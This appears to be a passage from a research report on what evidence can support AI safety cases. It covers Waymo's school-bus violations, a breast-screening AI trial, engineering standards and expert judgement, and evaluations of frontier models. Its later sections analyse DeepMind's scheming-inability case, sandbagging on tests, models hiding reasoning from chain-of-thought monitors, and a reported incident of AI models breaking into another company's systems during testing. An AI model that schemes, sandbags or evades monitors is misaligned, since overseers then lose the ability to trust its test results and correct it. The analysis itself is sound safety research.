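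Violations continued after the update. Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November with assurances about software updates. At least one later violation had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a low benchmark here.

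In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 remedy was adequate, since most of the incidents came after Waymo had reported it complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 cars are under review. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is some evidence of improvement, but schools close in summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. No rate can be calculated from the reply without the number of school-bus encounters.

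The crash comparisons at least cover driving around school buses. A July 2026 recall concerned cars that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this fault partly to a failure to recognise the zone. Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study both exclude freeways, so neither supports any claim about driving in these zones.

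### Monitoring after release

Unlike testing, monitoring can support a claim that the developer will notice a new fault and correct it before it hurts anyone. Koopman and his co-authors suggest this argument for systems that are bound to meet situations their designers missed. The developer must watch for near misses as well as accidents, and show that the chance of harm before a fault is fixed is low enough.

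The school-bus case gives real figures for such an argument. The update began 44 days after the first known case and reached the last car after 56 days. The number of violations before the fix matters as much as the number of days. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 100 injures a child. Twelve passes would then carry a risk of about 11% that at least one child is injured, which is high for a fault that the company found and fixed within two months. Correlated failures weaken the argument further, because many cars can meet the same trigger before anyone has analysed the first case, as when buses across a city pick up children in the same hour of the morning.

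Outsiders have much less data. A crash database omits violations that caused no crash, and the regulator learned about the Atlanta bus from the media. Even for crashes, Teoh and his co-authors had to reduce 1,692 overlapping reports to 977 incidents and then read them, and their results for 2021 to 2024 appeared in July 2026. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. Teoh and his co-authors want companies to be required to report mileage by month and location. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey says the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Until it improves, an assessor will depend mostly on the developer's monitoring data and will need to ask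 how the developer would notice a failure that caused no crash or complaint.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The road comparisons need a separate benchmark because nobody chose at random which trips a human would drive. In a randomised trial, the control group is the benchmark. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI.

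In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the other rows come from the trial report.

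| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed after screening and before the next round, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. The trial was designed to test the claim that AI does not increase this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just below 20%, so the trial supports the claim, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

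The two groups had only about 175 interval cancers between them. A trial would need about 1,900, and so more than a million women, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. As with road deaths, the most important events are so rare that data sufficient for studying more common events are not enough.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number diagnosed later stays the same. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers might have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Confirming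 this would require following the women for longer. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, for which interval cancers are a proxy.

### What randomisation adds, and what it leaves open

With so many women, random assignment makes the two groups nearly alike in every respect, including those that nobody measured. The median ages were 53.8 and 53.7, and the groups should also be similar in family history and breast density. Both groups were screened in the same period, so a new scanner or a change in referral habits would affect them about equally. Waymo can adjust its benchmark for location, but not for factors it has no data on. Non-randomised studies of AI screening have the same problem. The expert panel cites two that found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI, in line with the trial's 29%, but differences between the groups of women could explain part of those increases.

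A trial can also include a safety check before it ends. The researchers analysed results from the first 80,033 women early. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The review notes that this difference was not yet significant, and that the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

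Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the women, radiologists and equipment in the trial, but it doesn't make them representative of other places, so a clinic elsewhere has to argue that its own patients and scanners are similar enough. The trial's comparison group suits programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that many programmes, including Germany's, work this way. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI triage of the Swedish kind would save no reading, and the trial did not test how many more cancers that radiologist would find with the AI's help.

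As with cars, results from one software version may not apply to the next. The trial used Transpara 1.7, and the maker has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past examinations from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the shares were nearly the same, at 44.5% for version 2.1 and 45.0% for version 1.7.

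These figures support applying the trial's result to the new version. Under the Swedish procedure, a second radiologist reads any examination with a top score, so two people would look at more of the cancers with version 2.1. But a comparison on stored images cannot show how radiologists respond to the new scores. If they trust the program more, they may look less carefully at examinations with low scores and miss cancers they would have found before. A clinic that changes versions can check within months whether it is recalling more women for further tests. It has to wait about two years to check for interval cancers, and by then it may be using another version.

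## Evidence about the development process and from expert judgement

A clinic has to decide whether to switch to a new version of its screening program before that version has any results from patients. Part of its evidence will be about how the maker developed the program: which standard the engineers followed, what qualifications they had, who reviewed their work, how they searched for hazards and how they managed their data. This evidence is indirect because it does not come from observing what the system does. Dstl's *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the UK defence ministry's laboratory, treats evidence about the process and evidence about the product as separate perspectives that a safety case has to organise.

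### Complete lists and correct labels

Indirect evidence is often the only support for a claim that nothing is missing. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes SACE, a process for arguing that a whole autonomous system is safe. One of its claims is that the relevant operating scenarios are "completely and correctly identified". The evidence for this claim is a validation report, which records what people checked.

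McDermid and his co-authors think that in complex surroundings engineers can realistically look for hazards only one scenario at a time, so they will miss the hazards in any scenario they overlook. The scenarios depend on where the system is used. A humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory, but a thorough hazard analysis for the factory would not cover a resident leaning on the robot for support.

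Their approach splits the search for hazards into two analyses. The first covers perception errors, such as the car failing to recognise an ambulance. The second covers decisions that would be dangerous even if perception were perfect, such as not giving way to an ambulance that the car has recognised. An assessor who finds twenty perception errors in the hazard log and no dangerous decisions has good reason to ask how the team did the second analysis.

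A developer can also have two teams search for hazards separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the hazards, there are 24 in total. The teams found 23 between them, so about one is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two similar lists are therefore only weak evidence that the teams found every hazard, though lists with little in common are still strong evidence that they missed some.

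Claims about test labels need similar support. In the German stop-sign example, one wrong label in 1,000 halved the failure rate that testing alone could allow. A second person can check the labels by relabelling a random sample. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 3,000 relabelled pictures supports a claim that fewer than 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, provided the second person would notice an error. If both people overlook the same half-hidden sign, the wrong label passes the check. The safety case therefore needs records of the labelling rules and of whether the second person could see the first person's answers.

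### Why conformance says little about a trained model

Conformance to a standard is the most common kind of process evidence. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway's account of a 2014 workshop, describes the approach that software standards usually take. Engineers write requirements at several levels of detail, review whether each level follows from the one above, and test everything from single units to the whole system. No requirement in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, measures correctness or safety directly, but each may catch faults the others miss.

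With a trained model, some of these filters catch very little. This table compares a conventional program with a neural network that detects pedestrians.

| Typical requirement | What it shows about a conventional program | What it shows about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement | Every requirement has code, and all code has a purpose | Little, because no single weight corresponds to "find people in dark coats" |
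| Another engineer reviews the code | A reader found no wrong formula or missing case | Almost nothing about what the network learned, which is stored in millions of numbers |
| The tests run every part of the code | No part of the program went untried | Almost nothing, because one picture runs nearly all the code |
| Engineers test each unit against its specification | Each part works before the team combines them | Nothing about the layers, which have no specifications of their own |
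| The team controls versions and changes | The released program is the one that passed the tests | The same, if the team also controls the data and the weights |

The third row is the easiest to misread. For a conventional program, a coverage report shows when no test has run the code for low fuel. But a typical neural network does the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so testing it on one photograph of an empty road can produce a coverage figure near 100%, even though the test included no pedestrian.

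In the V-model, engineers work down from system requirements to detailed specifications and then back up through integration, with checks at every stage. Koopman argues that machine learning breaks this model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous, according to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026). *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) likewise finds that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the characteristics of learned software, though it notes that researchers have proposed adaptations to the car industry's standard.

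Rules can go out of date even for conventional software. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps, which may have reduced errors in assembly language but doesn't apply to most high-level languages. Conformance still matters for a car with a trained detector, because conventional software passes the detector's output to the brakes. But the safety case has to state which parts of the car the conformance covers.

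Even for those parts, a standard may deal with correctness more than safety. DO-178C assumes that a separate safety analysis of the aircraft has produced the right software requirements. The car standard ISO 26262 covers the design of an electronic stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, but Graydon and Holloway point out that deciding whether to fit one might affect safety more.

### What four vehicle standards require

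Four standards are relevant to cars that contain AI. ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) requires developers to control hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) calls for design, testing and monitoring measures against hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate system performance, rather than by a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) calls for developers to use safety-related properties of AI components to support a claim that the components pose no unreasonable risk. UL 4600 (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, ULSE, 2022) requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

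Conformance to ISO 26262 isn't enough to show that a car is safe, because the standard excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. For example, a detector might miss a pedestrian in fog even though every component is working as designed. ISO 21448 covers this case, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two standards together as insufficient for cars that drive themselves, and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

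UL 4600 comes closest to a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence. It sets criteria for judging a safety case, and *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that it doesn't prescribe the form of the safety case or which other standards to use. Its lists of matters to consider help support claims of completeness, but the scope text states that they are not exhaustive. The scope text also describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so the standard doesn't support a developer's use of conformance as proof of safety.

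A claim of conformance should name the edition, because these standards are changing. ISO lists all three of its standards as due for revision. A 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 of the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* opened on 14 October 2026. Part 8 covers change management, confidence in software tools and "proven in use" arguments.

Some developers cite standards that offer much weaker support. *Pitfall: Arguing via Compliance with an Inappropriate Safety Standard* (2019), another excerpt from the paper by Kane, Black and Koopman, describes carmakers that relied on internal software guidelines, which outsiders cannot examine and which sometimes fall short of accepted practice. A developer can partly address these problems by mapping its guidelines to a public standard. The excerpt also warns against citing AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, as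 a sign of safety, since using it has "essentially no predictive power". Elsewhere, the paper describes safety arguments that relied mainly on a supplier's reputation for other components.

### Expert judgement as a measuring instrument

When developers can't settle a claim with a test or a standard, they ask experts. An expert's estimate is a kind of measurement, so an assessor can ask how it was obtained and how accurate the expert's earlier estimates have been.

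Good elicitation starts with a question that a measurement could in principle answer, such as "In how many of 1,000 sudden fogs will the driver take over within 10 seconds?" Each expert answers alone, before any discussion, so that a senior colleague's opinion doesn't influence the rest. The expert gives a best estimate and a range, and writes down the reasons. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight.

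Experts' estimates need ranges because experts are often too sure of themselves. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. The errors probably weren't independent, since all seven were judging the same embankment, and the study is small. But the result is a good reason not to accept an expert's range without checking it.

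Test questions provide such a check. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten known quantities. A well-calibrated expert would miss about one, and would miss four or more only about 1% of the time. If this expert misses four, the developer should widen the expert's other ranges or give them less weight. But the test questions have to resemble the real one. An engineer who is well calibrated on braking distances may be poor at estimating how quickly bored drivers react.

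Experience does almost nothing to calibrate an expert's judgement about very rare events. An engineer who has worked 2,000 hours a year for 30 years has 60,000 hours of experience. If the engineer spends those hours watching a single machine that fails once in a million hours, they will probably never see it fail, and their experience would be much the same if it failed once in a billion hours. Records from many machines can help, but the evidence is then the records rather than the engineer's judgement.

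Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all think alike. *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a hypothetical car that uses the colour of people's shirts to predict whether they will step into the road, because it has learned from accidental patterns in its data. People planning a test might vary the pedestrian's size and the weather but not think of shirt colour. In the highway example, six specialists who had nothing to add to the hazard list could all have missed such a hazard for the same reason. Experts may also dismiss a hazard too quickly. Kane, Black and Koopman mention safety arguments in which a lightning strike on a moving vehicle might be ruled out as "unrealistic", although there are records of such strikes.

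A safety case uses expert judgement most safely to choose what to test, or as a cautious assumption that later data can correct. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) describes a way to make such corrections using safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If experts judge that a car will meet sudden fog at most once in 100,000 km, the developer can count these encounters across the fleet. If the rate is clearly higher, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. This works for fog, which is common enough to count, but would take far too long for a failure expected once in a billion hours.

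### Does a good process show that a product is safe?

Engineers have argued for decades about how much process evidence is worth. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a large gap between a good process and a low failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, defines its highest integrity level for continuous operation as no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, it prescribes a more rigorous process at higher levels, without a demonstration that the process achieves the rate. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, states that developing software to one of its levels does not assign that software a failure rate.

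McDermid, in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asks whether risk varies with these levels and discusses the advantages of evidence about the product. Habli and his co-authors quote his view that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

Product tests alone have never been enough either. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, point out that nobody flies a new aircraft design for billions of hours to measure its crash rate before it enters service. The aviation industry relies on thorough testing together with good engineering and safety culture. Makers of medical devices must run a quality system as well as test their products. In nuclear power, Guerra and Sheridan, in *Compliance with Standards or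 Claim-based Justification?*, regard conformance to standards and direct claims about the system as compatible.

The figures support this reply. Habli and his co-authors estimate that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per hour. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to a rate of 1 in a billion per flying hour, at least 100,000 times lower. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the 3/n rule would require three times that long without a failure. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take over 340 years.

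But the insufficiency of tests doesn't show that process evidence can provide the missing assurance. Defenders of process evidence often cite aviation's excellent safety record, but Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because developers' care might explain both why they follow standards and why their software is safe. Several people at their workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard. No one has properly measured the correlation between following standards and safety, which would be difficult because some assessors are stricter than others and many systems are used too little to reveal rare failures. A standard that worked for older aircraft may also work less well for more autonomous systems.

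The code of the C-130J transport aircraft illustrates how hard it is to get a clean comparison. Analysts found between 4 and 500 anomalies per thousand lines in its more critical programs, with the fewest in a program written in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Daniels (2019), who led one of the analysis teams, rejects the use of these figures as evidence about DO-178B in *Thorough Test Suite?*. Because of time pressure, his team had to analyse the code before anyone had tested it, so most of the software had not yet gone through the standard's full verification process. The range of results suggests that the way a team writes software matters, although the programs may also have differed in other ways.

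In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents. He proposes testing instead whether a standard reduces uncertainty about the software, and whether its higher levels reduce it more. Researchers could study this by experiment without waiting for accidents.

Habli and his co-authors offer the most useful way to combine the two positions. They want an explicit argument from the product evidence to each safety function, with process evidence to show that the product evidence is trustworthy. For example, a report of 30,000 tests without a failure supports a claim about the released detector only if records show that the team tested the released version, fixed the number of tests in advance and kept the test pictures out of training. The bound on the failure rate still comes from the tests. If the claim requires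 a rate far below that bound, a developer who relies on good process to cover the gap should record the gap as a residual doubt instead of assigning the process a failure rate.

This doubt is larger for trained models, because aviation's record comes mostly from conventional software. Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, and Wagner concede that nobody knows how to prove that technology based on machine learning will be safe. They say developers who release a self-driving car know only that it appears safe, so they also need to collect data from the road for the life of each vehicle.

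## Evidence about general-purpose AI models used inside other systems

A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can at least examine the training data and test every version. Many organisations instead build on a model that another company trained. A hospital might use one to summarise referral letters, and a factory to write code for its robots. These models, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series, are called general-purpose because they accept almost any text and can attempt almost any task a user describes.

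The hospital can't specify the model's inputs, because a letter may contain anything a doctor types. It can't draw a representative sample of future uses, because staff who like the summaries will soon ask the model to draft replies or check doses. It also can't inspect the training, because developers keep most of their data and methods private. If the model does well on a published set of medical questions, the answers may have been in its training data.

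How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the hospital allows the model only to summarise letters, and tests it on 3,000 of its own letters that mention an allergy. If no summary leaves the allergy out, the 3/n rule supports a claim that the model omits fewer than 1 allergy in 1,000, but only for the version and instructions the hospital tested. Testing on ordinary letters can't show that the model will ignore instructions that an attacker hides in a letter, or that it won't pursue aims of its own. For these claims, the hospital depends mostly on evidence from the developer.

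### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can't do a certain task, or seldom succeeds at it | The test tasks resemble the real one, and the model did its best |
| Attempts to provoke failures ("red-teaming") | Skilled people with a given amount of time couldn't get the model to do a certain harmful thing | Real attackers won't have more skill, time or luck |
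| The model's written reasoning | The model gave no sign of planning harm in the runs that someone checked | Whatever drives the model's actions appears in the text |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations | An internal pattern that researchers link to, say, deception was absent | The model can't deceive without that pattern |
| Usage records | Known kinds of harm occurred at a certain rate in past use | Somebody noticed the harm, and future uses and versions resemble past ones |

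The choice of test can greatly change how capable a model appears. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. An assessor who saw only the first result might have thought the model was nearly as capable as an experienced professional. DeepMind concluded that the model had reached a warning level but couldn't yet give attackers enough help to cause severe harm.

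For biological and chemical weapons, DeepMind used multiple-choice questions, among other tests. It treats the knowledge they cover as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model could help someone cause harm. A trial by Panoplia Laboratories tested more directly whether models give people such help. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either AI models or only the internet, then compared how well they did in a physical laboratory. Like the breast-screening trial, it measured what people achieved with the AI's help. The models in the trial included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so DeepMind could use the preliminary results only as indirect evidence about that model's successor.

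In red-teaming, a single success refutes the claim that a model won't do something, but how much a failure shows depends on who tried and for how long. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time on chemical and biological tasks, while less trained users gained little and sometimes did worse. A team made up only of novices would have missed the potential time savings. Some testers now get far less time with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A safety case that cites red-teaming should therefore state the testers' expertise, how long they tested and which version of the model they used. Gemini 3 Pro's testers used an earlier version, so DeepMind had to argue separately that the final one was not materially more capable.

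Interpretability could in principle distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it, which behavioural tests can't do directly. In practice, researchers would first have to show that they had found the right internal pattern and that the model had no other way to do the same thing. A customer who only has access to the model over the internet can't examine its internals.

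The developer also has far better usage records than any customer, because it can collect them from everyone who uses the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes past incidents and their severity among the considerations for accepting the remaining risk of misuse. But such records contain only what somebody was looking for. Waymo's crash data had the same weakness, so it could not show that the company's cars were passing school buses.

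### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme successfully

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The case relies almost entirely on capability tests. Showing that a model has no such aims is very hard, so they argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and about what could defeat its argument.

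The argument involves two abilities. Stealth (S) is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and the case sets the bar at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness (A) is knowledge of what one is and where one is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and seek more of it. Here a basic level is enough. If H stands for "the model causes severe harm by scheming", the argument is:

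H requires both S and A

the model lacks S, or it lacks A

therefore, not H

The logic is valid, and the conclusion still follows if the model has one of the two abilities but lacks the other.

The first premise rests on three ways a scheming model inside a company might do serious damage: sabotaging code, sabotaging research or leading people into bad decisions. Phuong and colleagues reason that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. For situational awareness, they cite earlier papers on how a deceptive model would have to reason about its own circumstances.

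The second premise rests on 16 tests, five of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The stealth tests cover several skills, such as concealing an action, influencing a person's decision and planning over a long game. Phuong and colleagues compared the model's results on the stealth tests with people's. The situational awareness tests are much more alike. In nine of the 11, the model has to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a setting in its own environment. The other two involve a broken tool and information in log files.

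Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on most of these tasks, and Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. They expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months. In the test of influencing decisions, however, current models swayed people undetected 35% to 56% of the time. This result doesn't refute the case, which requires only that the model fall short of the most skilled humans, but a safety case should report such successes alongside the failures.

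Later models have done somewhat better. DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro passed three of 11 situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, although the same report elsewhere mentions five. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported further gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. The *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 has a separate risk level for these two abilities. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of that level vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

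### From "failed these tasks" to "lacks the ability"

Test results measure a model's performance on a set of tasks. Using them in a safety case to support a claim about a useful ability assumes that the tasks are good proxies for that ability.

A model can fail a task even when it has the ability being tested, for example because it uses tools badly or stops too early. A developer can sometimes fix these weaknesses by improving the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory, without changing the model. The tasks may also be harder than their real-world equivalents. In most of the tests of situational awareness, the model has to discover facts about its surroundings within a single session. In real use, an engineer might paste those facts into a prompt, or the model might collect them over weeks in a stored memory. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may be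 too hard or too specific, and that the human results they had for comparison were few and noisy.

The similarity of the tasks also limits what the tests can show. A model with no awareness of its situation would fail nine of the 11 tests, and so would a model that was otherwise well aware of its situation but couldn't handle blocked settings. To tell them apart, a developer would need to test other parts of the definition, such as what the model knows about its own training and deployment.

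Even with a perfect set of tasks, the safety case still depends on the assumption that the model did its best. Deliberately underperforming in a test is called "sandbagging". A model that can't do a task and one that chooses to fail it get the same score, so more tests of the same kind don't help. A model would normally sandbag only if it realised that it was being tested and that a high score might have consequences for it, which is itself situational awareness. The tests are therefore least reliable on models that have this ability, which are the ones the safety case is meant to catch. Because sandbagging could affect both sets of tests at once, the slack in the argument doesn't protect against it.

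Phuong and colleagues list sandbagging as a possible defeater but don't rule it out. A developer could look for it by giving the model extra training on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in the score would suggest the ability was already there. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a study of ten detection methods in December 2025. A developer who relied on any such method in a safety case would have to state how often the method catches a model known to be holding back.

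The conclusion may also have quickly become outdated. Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without a human directing them. These were another company's models, so the incident is not evidence against DeepMind's 2025 results. But it does make it much harder to argue that today's most capable models lack such abilities.

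### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what is called a chain of thought. Reading it can help check the assumption that a model is trying its best on a test, because a model that intends to fail may write that down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, describes chains of thought as a "unique opportunity" for safety, but warns that monitoring them misses some misbehaviour.

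That opportunity is shrinking. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems might erode. The institute then used its pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models easy to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Journalists had reported similar concerns in September. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as more capable but better at avoiding monitoring, and Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking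 AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, covered research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

If a model writes that it plans to fail a test, that is still strong evidence of a problem. But harmless-looking text, which a safety case would usually cite, now provides less support than it did, because a model that needs no written reasoning for a task can misbehave without leaving a trace in the text.

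A developer can measure the loss by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much the monitor catches. Suppose it catches 95 of 100 planted cases with an old model and 70 of 100 with a new one. The share it catches has fallen by about a quarter, but the number it misses, which determines the risk, has risen sixfold, from 5 to 30. An argument that relied on the 95% would need revising even though the monitor hadn't changed. Planted cases are also proxies, since a model's own misbehaviour may look different. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

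### A proposal to start from hazards

Some safety engineers think that cases like DeepMind's have the wrong foundation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record does not support safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries use.

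Feakins and colleagues mainly object that most safety cases for the most capable models start at deployment. The developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it may release the model. In aviation, such tests only supplement careful design. Feakins and colleagues also question how AI researchers define the danger. They ask whether a model that learns a goal slightly different from the intended one becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars.

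One proposed method is to list hazardous events, eliminate those it can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record the remaining risk for a named owner to accept. An example of the method, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, has the top claim that a model does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction. The argument for each event covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.

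A model can learn dangerous facts about weapons from its training data, which are too large for anyone to remove every such fact. The developer therefore uses human ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone must then accept the remaining risk, and also accept that training on human ratings can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

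This improves on a list of test scores by showing what the developer did about each hazard and who accepted the remaining risk. But it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Both measures in the example are forms of training applied to the same model, so one prompt might defeat both, and the argument still needs tests to show how often that happens. Feakins and colleagues concede that formal methods and many quantitative techniques will probably not work well on such models.

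Deciding when to stop adding safety measures is also difficult. If risk is probability times severity, even a tiny chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity counts as an unbounded risk. The paper draws on the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop once the burden of further measures would grossly outweigh their benefit. Applying this principle requires an estimate of each measure's benefit, and such estimates are scarce for these models. There is also no established standard to follow. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still described best practice as something to develop with the industry, and said it might later inform formal standards.

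### A robot maker looks for a component safety case

A company that buys a part for a safety-critical product normally expects the supplier to provide a component safety case, an argument about the part's safety that the buyer can cite in the safety case for the whole product. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use DeepMind's case this way. Their example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so its safety team only has to address what changes when the agent writes it. The risk of injury must stay very low, and losses from faulty code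 must stay below $10 million.

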